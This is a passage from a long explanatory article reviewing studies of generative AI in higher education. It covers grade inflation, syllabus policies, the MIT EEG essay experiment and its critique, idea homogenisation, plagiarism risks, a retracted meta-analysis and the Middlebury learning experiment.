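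Texas law requires public universities to post their undergraduate syllabuses online, and this university also publishes how many students in each course received each grade. Chirikov studied the 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025 with more than 20 students each time. They span 84 departments and account for 507,076 enrolments, which count a student once for each course taken.

Chirikov measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of its required tasks that involve writing or coding, which chatbots do well. A language model listed the tasks in each syllabus for autumn 2022. A course that requires students to read articles, write an essay, solve problems and give a presentation has an exposure of 0.25, because one of its four tasks is writing. The university published these syllabuses in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, so no instructor could have designed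 a course around it. Coding made up only about 1% of tasks, so the study is mostly about writing.

### How much grades rose

Chirikov used a difference-in-differences design to compare how grades changed after 2022 in courses with more and less exposure to AI. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding than in a course with neither, a difference equal to about 30% of the 2022 share, which was 44%. The grade average rose by 0.12 points more on a 4-point scale. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) gives 0.12 as the estimate for courses with a lot of homework, but it is the estimate for all 319 courses.

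The 13-point estimate is for an extreme case, because three-quarters of the courses had an exposure of 0.36 or less. For a course with the average exposure of 0.24, the estimate is about three points. The share of As rose by 3.8 points between 2022 and 2025, from 44.0% to 47.8%, so exposure to AI could account for most of that increase. It could account for only about a third of the rise in the grade average, from 3.40 to 3.49. The rest of the rise in the average occurred in courses of all kinds.

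These calculations may understate AI's influence on grades. Chatbots can also solve problem sets, which Chirikov did not count as exposed work, so AI may have raised grades in the comparison courses too.

Grades changed mostly near the top of the scale. In courses highly exposed to AI, the shares of A-minus and B-plus grades fell as the share of As rose, while the share of Ds and Fs did not change. AI seems to have helped students who were already close to an A, or at least raised their marks.

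### Did AI do the work, or did students learn more?

Grades could have risen because chatbots had taught students to write better, or because stronger students had moved into writing courses. Chirikov argues that either change would raise marks in exams as well as homework. If AI was doing the work, marks should rise mainly where students write unsupervised at home.

Chirikov therefore split the courses at the median share of the final grade that came from take-home work, which was 30%. In courses below the median, exposure to AI had almost no effect on the share of As (1.7 points, with a margin of error of about nine). The effect was 16 points larger in courses above the median, with a margin of error of about 12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The grade average followed the same pattern, but the difference was small enough to be due to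 chance.

The second check is a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Chirikov repeated the analysis with oral presentations, which a chatbot cannot deliver for a student, in place of writing and coding. The estimate was six points and not statistically significant. Its margin of error is about 18 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from −12 to +24. That range includes the 13 points found for writing and coding, so the placebo test is much weaker support than the homework test.

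The homework test cannot distinguish cheating from learning, and Chirikov never observed any student using AI. If students learned from a chatbot's comments on their drafts, they would probably learn more in courses with more drafts, and marks would rise most in homework-heavy courses even if nobody cheated. Only an unaided test, like those in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), can show whether the students learned anything.

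Instructors may also have changed how they mark. In Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026), Chirikov says instructors have a reason to be lenient because promotion often depends partly on students' evaluations. Leniency towards essays in particular would make the estimate too high. An instructor who suspects that half the essays are AI-written but cannot prove it may well give an A instead of an A-minus. Chirikov checked that changes of instructor did not explain the result, but that check cannot detect instructors who stayed and became more generous.

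Other instructors may have become stricter or replaced essays with exams. Because Chirikov fixed each course's exposure at its 2022 level, such changes would make the estimate too low. The most likely explanation for the Texas results is that students had AI do some of their homework, since grades rose after ChatGPT's release and in the courses more exposed to AI. It is less clear how much of the rise this explains, particularly with data from only one university.

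### The Israeli study

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, reached a similar conclusion about a leading Israeli university. Their study, which first circulated in 2025, covers about 37,000 students and 5,700 courses from 2018 to 2024. They called a course AI-compatible if at least 40% of the grade came from work that AI could help with, such as take-home exams, and incompatible if no more than 10% did. They then compared each student's marks in the two kinds of course.

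In the first year after ChatGPT's release, marks in AI-compatible courses rose by 0.97 points out of 100 relative to other courses, and in the second year by 1.48. Hausman and colleagues estimate that students who used AI in the first year gained about 3.5 points, which implies that a little over a quarter of students used it. They assume that AI did not change other students' marks.

The estimates shrink when Hausman and colleagues compare each AI-compatible course with a similar incompatible one. The first-year gain falls to about 0.6 points, and the second-year gain is no longer distinguishable from zero. The two kinds of course differed from the start, with AI-compatible classes half the size of the others and averaging a mark of 90, against 84.

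Grades bunched together in both Texas and Israel. The gains in Texas were near the top of the scale, while those in Israel were largest among weaker students, and the chance of failing there fell by about 30%.

The studies also disagree about presentations. Hausman and colleagues count them as AI-compatible, presumably because a chatbot can write the script and slides. If they are right, presentations are a poor placebo for Chirikov, because AI should have some effect on them.

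Hausman and colleagues also found that students who took their introductory courses after ChatGPT's release did 0.9 points better in second-year AI-compatible courses than earlier students had, but 0.5 points worse in courses where AI could not help. They conclude that early experience with AI undermines basic skills, but the 0.5-point drop is within the margin of error, so it is at most weak evidence of lost skill.

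### A larger American study finds less

The most recent and most cautious of the three studies is *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It analysed the grades of 122,663 students in 1,391 courses at a public university in the American Midwest. The researchers used 2019 syllabuses to measure exposure as the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work.

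The study uses 2019 because the pandemic makes comparisons difficult. From 2020 to 2022, grades in courses with unsupervised work were about 0.06 points lower, relative to other courses, than before the pandemic. If that gap would have closed without ChatGPT, the fair comparison is with the years before the pandemic, and relative grades rose by only 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the gap would have lasted, the fair comparison is with the pandemic years, and relative grades rose by 0.07 points, a rise too large to attribute to chance.

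Zumel Dumlao and colleagues conclude that there is no robust evidence of an effect, without choosing between these figures. Their term-by-term results favour the lower figure, because the gap in grades had already closed during 2022. However, the course withdrawal rate had not fully returned to normal. Even on the least favourable assumptions, they rule out a rise of more than 0.11 points, about a third of the step from a B to a B-plus.

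| | Chirikov | Hausman and colleagues | Zumel Dumlao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Texas | Israel | American Midwest |
| Measure of exposure | Share of tasks that are writing or coding | At least 40% of the grade from AI-compatible work | Share of the grade from unsupervised work |
| Effect on average grade | +0.12 out of 4 | +0.97, then +1.48, out of 100 | +0.01 to +0.07 out of 4 |
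| Effect on the share of As | +13 points | Not comparable | +3 to +11 points |
| Effect on failures | None | About 30% fewer | None |

The studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. The margins of error on the two American estimates of average grades overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues convert the first-year Israeli result to between 0.04 and 0.10 points on the American scale, which is similar to the American estimates. They found no change in failures, but fewer than 1% of grades at the Midwestern university were fails, so AI could not have reduced them much.

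The sharpest disagreement is about A grades. At the Midwestern university, the share of As in courses with more unsupervised work had been rising since 2016, so some of the later rise may have been unrelated to AI. Chirikov tested for an earlier trend in Texas and found none, but such tests can easily miss one. In the Midwestern data, a trend large enough to create a false effect of 0.12 points would go undetected half the time. Chirikov's estimate barely changes, from 13 points to 11, when the analysis starts in 2021, which supports the Texas finding.

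Based on these studies, AI has probably raised grades for unsupervised work, but by a small amount in a typical course. None of the studies extends beyond 2025, so they do not cover the agents that can now complete whole assignments.

### New rules, much the same assessments

Instructors have changed their rules more than their assessments. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabuses from the Texas university, issued between 2021 and 2025. Academic integrity was the main theme in 63% of course materials in spring 2023 and 49% in autumn 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). Over the same period, the share asking students to acknowledge their use of AI rose from 1% to 29%. Very strict policies became less common in every field except the arts and humanities.

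The rules now depend on the task. Among policies that mention drafting or revising, 79% forbid AI for that work, compared with 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and other technical work, and 17% for editing or proofreading. Oxford would class a student who polishes her own essay with a chatbot as a plagiarist, but she would probably be within the rules of most Texas courses that address the question.

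Writing is therefore both the work in which instructors most often ban AI and the main source of the rise in grades. This suggests that many students ignore the bans but doesn't prove it, because some writing courses allow AI. Comparing grades in writing courses with and without a ban would be a better test.

In autumn 2025, 37% of the 319 courses in the grade study still had no AI policy in the syllabus. *From Caution to Adoption*, a study of one university's AI policy for syllabuses, cites a survey in which 87% of students said they knew when to use AI, but only 41% had learned this from a syllabus.

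Assessments have changed less. At the Midwestern university, half or less of a typical student's grade came from unsupervised work before the pandemic. The share rose to nearly 100% when teaching went online, fell to about 60% by autumn 2022, and has stayed between 50% and 63% since ChatGPT's release. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues note that instructors may have made the work itself harder, which a syllabus would not show. At the Israeli university, 40% of the staff surveyed had not changed their courses in response to students' use of AI.

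### Unfair competition

Most students in the Dartmouth survey thought that AI had made take-home work unfair. As a rough estimate from the Texas figures, a course at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI would gain about four more As per 100 students than one at the 25th. This advantage matters to a student who chose a course with exams and is competing for the same internship as students from a more exposed course, but it is modest.

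Unfairness within a course could be much greater, and average grades cannot reveal it. Suppose an instructor always gives As to the best 30 essays out of 100. Twenty students use AI, and ten of them overtake ten students who wrote their own. The share of As is still 30%, but ten honest students have lost an A. As Chirikov told Times Higher Education, "if grades stay flat, that does not mean assessment is valid". The Israeli results fit this example, since marks rose in courses without standardised grading but showed no clear change in courses with it.

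Where there is no such limit, honest students keep their grades, but those grades look less impressive next to their classmates'. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no sign that AI had helped weaker students more or less than stronger ones. They compared students by their earlier grades and had no record of who used AI, so this finding does not settle the question of fairness.

### What a grade tells an employer

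A grade is useful to an employer if it separates applicants who can do the work from those who can't. An A is less useful for this when more students have one, even if they all earned it honestly. This problem is older than ChatGPT. Chirikov cites figures from Harvard, where the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025. At the Midwestern university, grades were already rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic, and they are now 0.14 points above their earlier level. Even the largest effect that Zumel Dumlao and colleagues cannot rule out would add only 0.06 points in a typical course.

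AI could also do damage by changing which students get good grades. Hausman and colleagues argue that this has happened, and that grades are losing their value as a signal to employers. They report more inconsistencies in how students rank after ChatGPT's release. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested the same idea using scores from the SAT and ACT, standardised tests that many American students take before university. Before the pandemic, among students in the same course, an SAT score 100 points higher was associated with a grade 0.21 points higher. The link has since weakened overall, but no more in courses with unsupervised work than in others.

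The SAT comparison is reassuring evidence that grades still rank students by the ability they arrived with. It is much weaker evidence of what they learned at university, which is what an employer hopes a degree will add. Two students with the same SAT score could leave with the same grades even if one wrote her essays and the other had a chatbot write them, and the comparison would not detect the difference.

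Students and staff also disagree about how much any lost skill will matter at work. Hausman and colleagues asked both groups how students' use of AI would affect their productivity in a job, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average answer was almost 3 among students and 0.6 among staff. Students may be more familiar with what the tools can do, while staff may have a clearer view of what students struggle to do without them.

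No employers took part in these studies, so the studies cannot show whether recruiters trust grades less than before. If recruiters do lose trust, Chirikov expects a greater need for other ways to screen applicants, including tests of core skills. Such tests would favour students who did their own work, if employers supervised the tests.

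## The MIT essay experiment: authorship, originality and accidental plagiarism

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) watched students write essays and then interviewed them. The team wanted to learn whether students wrote their own essays and whether they felt that they had, which grades cannot show. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) reported that people who wrote with a chatbot showed weaker connections between brain regions, had trouble quoting their essays and felt less that the essays were their own.

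The team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston and analysed the essays of 54, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* In each of three sessions, students had 20 minutes to write a short essay on an SAT question, such as "should we always think before we speak?" One group of 18 used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as its only source of information. Another 18 used Google without its AI answers, and the remaining 18 could not go online.

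In a fourth session, 18 of the 54 participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Each returned to a topic they had already written about. The four sessions took place over four months.

Students wore electrode caps that measured voltage changes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Researchers can use these recordings to calculate connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. After the first three sessions, the groups compared as follows.

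| Group | Brain connectivity | Quoting their own essay | Feeling that the essay was theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Weakest | Significantly worse than the other two groups | Weakest |
| Google | In between | No different from the unaided group | In between |
| No tools | Strongest | No different from the Google group | Strongest |

In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than before, but it was still weaker than in people who had written unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues saw this as a possible lasting harm from relying on a chatbot, which they called "cognitive debt".

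### The criticisms

The most detailed critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), is by psychologists in Vienna and Dresden. They calculate that such an experiment needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual target of 80% would take about 100 people, and the MIT experiment's 54 participants give only about an even chance. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance.

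The statistics behind the EEG results are hard to check. The team ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, about 50 of 1,000 tests would come out significant at the usual 5% threshold. The team said it corrected for this where necessary, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how consistently it did so.

They also object to how the team counted connections. In the paper, a connection counts as significant if it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so the count does not measure how active anyone's brain was. A group could have the higher count by being slightly ahead on 40 connections, even if it was far behind on ten. By the paper's own count, the ChatGPT group was ahead of the unaided group in one frequency range, the beta band, so the pattern is less consistent than the summary suggests.

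Even a sound measure of connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deep engagement, inefficient thinking or being overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could come from shifts in attention or a lack of motivation. The EEG results establish little beyond the unsurprising point that writing an essay takes more mental work than asking AI to write one.

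The fourth session matters most for the claim of lasting harm and is the weakest part of the study. Only 18 people took part, split between the two directions of the tool switch. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, pointed out to Scientific American that they were rewriting an essay on a familiar topic, which may use different mental resources from writing a new one. A fair comparison would have included people who wrote about a familiar topic without switching tools.

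The paper also contradicts itself about this session. In the results section, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion section they quoted less accurately, as Stanković and colleagues point out. The abstract matches the discussion. Until the team corrects one version, the fourth session is not reliable evidence about memory.

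In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumb" or cause "brain damage", and say they expect other researchers to add studies with different people and tasks. They also ask journalists to avoid the word "harm", which is a little unfair when the paper's title refers to debt and its abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed". The FAQ dates from the start of peer review, before the critique by Stanković and colleagues, so it does not address the inconsistencies.

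### Who feels like the author

The findings on quoting and ownership bear most directly on authorship, and they do not depend on the EEG. Google users looked things up but wrote their own sentences, and they quoted their essays as well as people who had used no tools. This suggests that people remember sentences because they composed them, and that using a tool does not in itself harm memory. With 18 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between Google users and the unaided group.

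Quoting a sentence is a narrow test of authorship, since a student who used ChatGPT might be unable to quote the essay but still able to defend it. Stanković and colleagues note that AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to recall, and that knowing one's argument matters more than reciting a sentence. The interviewers did ask students about their arguments, but the MIT paper does not report the answers.

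Stanković and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users may have felt less like authors simply because they had written less of the essay. This is a criticism of the MIT paper's talk of a "diminished sense of cognitive agency", but it makes the students' worry about ownership look more reasonable. If the chatbot did much of the writing, a student is right to feel that the essay is not quite hers.

Students can feel like the authors of their essays without being pleased with them. After the first session, the unaided group was less satisfied with its essays than the other groups. Its satisfaction rose later but never reached the Google group's. Students who use ChatGPT may therefore be giving up some sense of ownership for an essay they like better, which would help explain why students keep using AI while worrying about it.

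The experiment probably overstates the loss of ownership in ordinary coursework. Participants had only 20 minutes and complained of a lack of time, and such a short limit encourages people to take whatever the chatbot offers. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, told Scientific American that students "would and should interact with AI in a different way" in the real world. A student who spends a week on an essay and asks a chatbot to criticise each draft does far more of the thinking than the MIT volunteers did, although one who starts the night before the deadline is in much the same position as they were.

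Given these results, students who used ChatGPT are likely to remember their essays less well and so do worse in an oral examination about them, even if they used the tool within the rules. Poor recall does not prove misuse, since students also forget essays they wrote themselves.

### How researchers measure sameness

An essay can be a student's own work and still resemble other students' essays. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes homogenisation in writing as a loss of variety across people, whose essays become more alike in their claims, examples or phrasing. A reader can't detect this from a single essay, because one that seems original on its own may closely resemble many others.

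Researchers usually measure how alike texts are by cosine similarity. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

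For example, three essays might have the very short lists (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), each with a length of 5. The similarity of the first two is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 25, or 0.96. The first and third score 0.6, and the second and third 0.8. The group's score is the average of the three, about 0.79. A higher score means the essays are more alike. Essays on the same question score fairly high even when they are written independently, so a group's score is meaningful only when compared with that of a similar group.

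The MIT team compared the phrases, names and topics in participants' essays and found that essays resembled others from the same group. This was true of all three groups, including the one that wrote unaided, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the essays more alike. Stanković and colleagues also note that some comparisons by topic rest on as few as two to four essays per group. Other experiments provide better evidence on similarity, but few of them involve university coursework.

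### Better ideas, but the same ones

The clearest results come from brainstorming. Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or with no help, and had other people rate the ideas. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main results. Ideas produced with ChatGPT were rated more creative by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations, depending on the experiment.

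Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch then used the same data to measure how much the ideas differed from one another, in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania, 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that every idea in the group without AI was unique.

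The toy is the most striking example, but across five experiments the ChatGPT groups' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Each of the nine people who used the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle" may well have found it charming, as might a rater who saw it only once. A chatbot favours likely answers, so people who ask it similar questions tend to get similar replies without knowing what the others got.

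Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, but later reviews also link AI to less diverse ideas. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that the ideas of people working with AI were less diverse by 0.86 SD, a large effect. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas from AI systems were less diverse than ideas from people in all five datasets it examined. The difference ranged from 0.38 to more than 5 SD, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

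Essays and stories are closer to what students hand in. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found each human-written essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but were more alike. The GPT-4 essays had no human author, so the essay comparison predicts what would happen if students handed in whole chatbot essays, which few admit to doing.

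Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, tested a more common use of AI, revising an essay that a student has already written. They took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the American electoral college from a public dataset and had an AI model rewrite each one in three ways. One prompt asked the model only to improve the essay, another to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and a third to rewrite the essay in its own way. A second model, GPT-5, then rated the structure of every version.

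The essays got better, but the variance in their cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, which means the standard deviation fell by about half. If this happened because the weakest writers' essays became as coherent as the best, few lecturers would object. The range of perspectives in the essays grew. Their depth of argument became more varied when the prompt gave specific instructions and more uniform when it was less specific.

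No students took part in the rewriting, which limits what the study can show about them. Inoshita and colleagues gave each of their prompts to all 1,375 essays, while real students would ask for different things and reject some of the suggestions. They also used one AI model to rate another's prose. They reduced the risk of favouritism by comparing the spread of the ratings rather than the ratings themselves, but a model may still give more similar ratings to texts in a familiar style.

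Real students may escape much of the effect. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes at Middlebury College, essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than essays by students without it. Contractor and Reyes suggest that an open-ended essay question allows many good answers, whereas people who ask a chatbot for an idea tend to settle on the same few.

### When AI makes people alike

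The stage at which people use AI seems to matter a great deal. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors with different amounts of AI help. The metaphors became more alike mainly when AI supplied the ideas. When people thought of the ideas themselves, their metaphors kept most of their variety even if AI helped with the writing.

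Students use AI both to come up with ideas and to phrase them. Help with phrasing seems fairly harmless to originality, but help with ideas does not. If 100 students each ask a chatbot for a dissertation topic on social media and mental health, their supervisors can expect many near-duplicates, even if every student then does all the work themselves.

Relying more heavily on AI also makes the problem worse. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), average quality rose as AI use spread, but diversity fell, most steeply where the AI's output went straight into the final version. When both the human and the AI contributed, the work stayed more varied, though less so than work done without AI. A chatbot may therefore help early users stand out, but it will not help those who start once everyone has one.

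People's goals also make some difference. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) compares stories written for technical quality with stories written to stand out. Writers who had AI and a reason to stand out produced a modestly more varied set of stories, with slightly lower technical quality. The extra variety remained when the researchers compared stories with the same quality score, so it did not come only from weaker writing. A marking scheme that rewards only clear structure and correct prose gives students little reason to look beyond the chatbot's first suggestion.

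### Copying without knowing

Students may also fear that using a chatbot will lead them to plagiarize without knowing it. Most students in the Philippine survey named plagiarism as an ethical concern about AI, although the question did not separate accidental from deliberate copying. Honest students have some reason for concern, because AI text comes without a list of the works it draws on.

A chatbot writes word by word, so it rarely reproduces a long passage by chance. If a model gave each word in a particular ten-word phrase a probability of 12%, the chance of producing the whole phrase would be less than one in a billion. But a model can learn to repeat a passage that appears very often in its training text. If each next word has a probability of 99%, the chance of producing 50 words in a row exactly is about 60%. Famous quotations and standard definitions are the most likely to be repeated,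 so a student who pastes in a chatbot's definition runs a greater risk of accidental plagiarism than one who asks for comments on her own argument.

The experiments on sameness do little to show how often this happens, because they compare texts with one another and not with everything in print. In the Middlebury experiment, access to AI did not bring essays closer to the reading students were given. However, cosine similarity compares the meaning of whole texts, so one copied sentence would barely affect the score. Researchers on teaching have neglected such questions. Mak and colleagues found six earlier reviews of generative AI in university computing courses, and only three discussed ethical issues.

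A student also risks unknowingly matching a classmate's work. If the nine people who came up with "Build-a-Breeze Castle" had been in one seminar, their tutor might reasonably have suspected them of working together. Plagiarism software that compares essays with each other could flag the shared phrase, and none of the nine could explain where it came from without admitting they had used a chatbot.

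A chatbot can summarise a historian's argument without naming the historian. A student who restates that summary in her own words is presenting someone else's idea without credit, which is plagiarism even though text-matching software would not detect it. She can guard against this by finding the source of each of the chatbot's claims before using it.

A chatbot can invent a reference because it produces references as it produces sentences, by predicting what usually comes next. The result may have a plausible author, journal and year, but the article may not exist. Citing a nonexistent article is not plagiarism, because no source has been copied, but it can lead to a misconduct case, as it did for the postgraduate in the OIA's summaries. British students have become less worried about false results, which suggests that they trust chatbots more, but not that the references are now reliable.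 Students can easily remove this risk by looking up every source before handing in the essay.

The worry about sameness has the best experimental support when AI supplies the ideas. The evidence comes from several independent teams and thousands of participants, but includes few university essays. The small MIT experiment is the only evidence here for the worry that the work is not one's own, but that worry also needs less proof, because students know how much of an essay they wrote. The fear of copying without knowing has the weakest support. There are good reasons to think that it happens, and the OIA's case shows that bad references can get a student into trouble, but neither measures how often this happens to students who use AI carefully.

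## The Middlebury experiment: does AI help students learn?

For about a year, the best-known evidence that ChatGPT helps students learn was a meta-analysis, a study that averages the results of many earlier ones, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China. In May 2025, Wang and Fan calculated from 51 studies that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile. The paper drew nearly half a million readers and more than 500 citations, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it on 22 April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal's inquiries.

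### Why the journal withdrew the paper

Springer Nature retracted Wang and Fan's study largely because two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, described its problems in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* lists their main objections. Wang and Fan included a retracted study, several they had mislabelled, and others that were very small or reported implausibly large effects. They also failed to weight the studies properly. Even the chart of results in their own paper suggested an average effect of about 0.5 SD.

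Weighting matters because small studies are unreliable. If one study of 20 students finds a gain of 1.5 SD and another of 400 students finds 0.1 SD, the simple average is 0.8 SD, but the average weighted by sample size is only 0.17 SD.

Correcting the calculations in Wang and Fan's paper would not have made its findings reliable, because many of the studies it combined had unsuitable control groups. If one class practises problems with ChatGPT while another listens to a lecture, and the first class does better, the practice may explain the difference. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, discusses this problem in the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. Williamson describes how Alyssa Lawson and colleagues checked the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and another favourable meta-analysis, and found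 that most of the studies lacked comparable control groups.

ChatGPT may still be useful for learning. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) argues that mismatched control groups and poor measures of learning could make the pooled figures too low as well as too high. Other researchers have the same problem as Wang and Fan. Williamson also cites a review by František Bartoš and co-authors of almost 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning, which found severe publication bias (studies with favourable results are more likely to be published) and effects that varied enormously between studies. One carefully run experiment is more informative than an average of this kind.

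### How the experiment worked

The Middlebury College experiment by Contractor and Reyes avoids most of these problems. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates took part. The recruitment material described the experiment as "a study on learning" and did not mention AI. Each session ran in two computer rooms at once, and Contractor and Reyes randomly chose which room could use AI and which students sat there. Students in the AI room found ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, already open and logged in. Students in the other room could use Google, Wikipedia and the library website, but not AI. Two staff members watched each room.

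Each student had to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Most knew little about their topic and got about 30% of the questions right on a short initial test. They then had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words, with the help of a roughly five-minute introductory text. Immediately afterwards, they took an unaided test of five new questions.

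About a week later, 205 of them came back for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay on a related question, again unaided. Nobody had told them to expect more tests on the topic, and none said they had studied it in between. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets for a prize draw.

### What the students learned

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 SD. Each question was worth 20 points, so the gain was about one extra correct answer for every three students. Only about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If access made no difference to the others, the gain for those who used it was about ten points.

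A week later, the students without AI had fallen to 50.0%, and the AI group was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

That result is weaker than the one Contractor and Reyes reported in July 2026. They revised the paper in October, and several estimates changed.

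| Gain from access to AI | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 6.7 points (0.27 SD) | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Test a week later | 5.1 points (0.27 SD) | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
| Quality of essay written with AI available | 0.17 SD | 0.34 SD |
| Quality of unaided essay a week later | 0.20 SD | 0.24 SD |

Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the October version. The result of the first test hardly changed, but the later one went from statistically significant to borderline. With only about 100 students in each group, small decisions can make a large difference to the results.

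Cheating inflated the result of the first test. Students were caught breaking the test rules, or later admitted it, in 3.9% of cases in the group without AI, and the rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain, but when they leave out students who admitted cheating, the gain falls from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody was caught cheating, or admitted it, on the second test. Although the first result is too high and the second could be due to chance, both tests showed a gain, so a modest benefit is the most likely explanation.

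The essays support this. Graders, who did not know which students had used AI, rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD better. Some of that difference came from ChatGPT's own writing, since a detector classed about 29% of that group's text as AI-written, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The essays students wrote without AI a week later are a fairer test of learning. The AI group's were still 0.24 SD better, although this difference is also not statistically significant.

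Some of the students who were not allowed to use AI probably used it anyway in the first session. The detector flagged 6.6% of the text they wrote in that session but only 0.3% of what they wrote a week later, so detector error probably doesn't explain the first figure. If so, the experiment slightly understates the effect of AI.

The essays written with AI were better, but they were about as similar to one another as those written without it. Average cosine similarity was 0.788 in the group without AI and 0.003 higher in the group with it.

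Contractor and Reyes point out that a gain of 0.28 SD is almost the same as the average from structured human tutoring programmes (0.29 SD) and well above the median for educational trials (0.10 SD). The second comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the 0.10 SD median comes from standardised tests, which cover far more than a single topic students read about minutes earlier.

A more useful comparison is with 14 other randomised experiments on students, including some in schools. Contractor and Reyes counted only experiments with a control group without AI and an unaided test. The average gain was 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of what Wang and Fan reported.

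### Why AI might have helped

Students in both rooms spent about 33 minutes on the task, so AI did not help by making them work longer. The AI group spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. But the shift was only about five percentage points, or less than two minutes, which seems too small to explain most of the gain.

The explanations students got from ChatGPT are a more likely cause. In the AI group, 56% asked it to explain a concept, while 29% asked it to draft text. A student who did not understand how CRISPR can cut the wrong piece of DNA could ask ChatGPT instead of rereading the same paragraph. The AI group also enjoyed the task slightly more, by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

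### Having AI explain, and having it write

The average gain combines students who used ChatGPT as a tutor with students who had it write for them. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the AI users into augmentation users, automation users and those who did both. The table compares each group with the students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations.

| | Students | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
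|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

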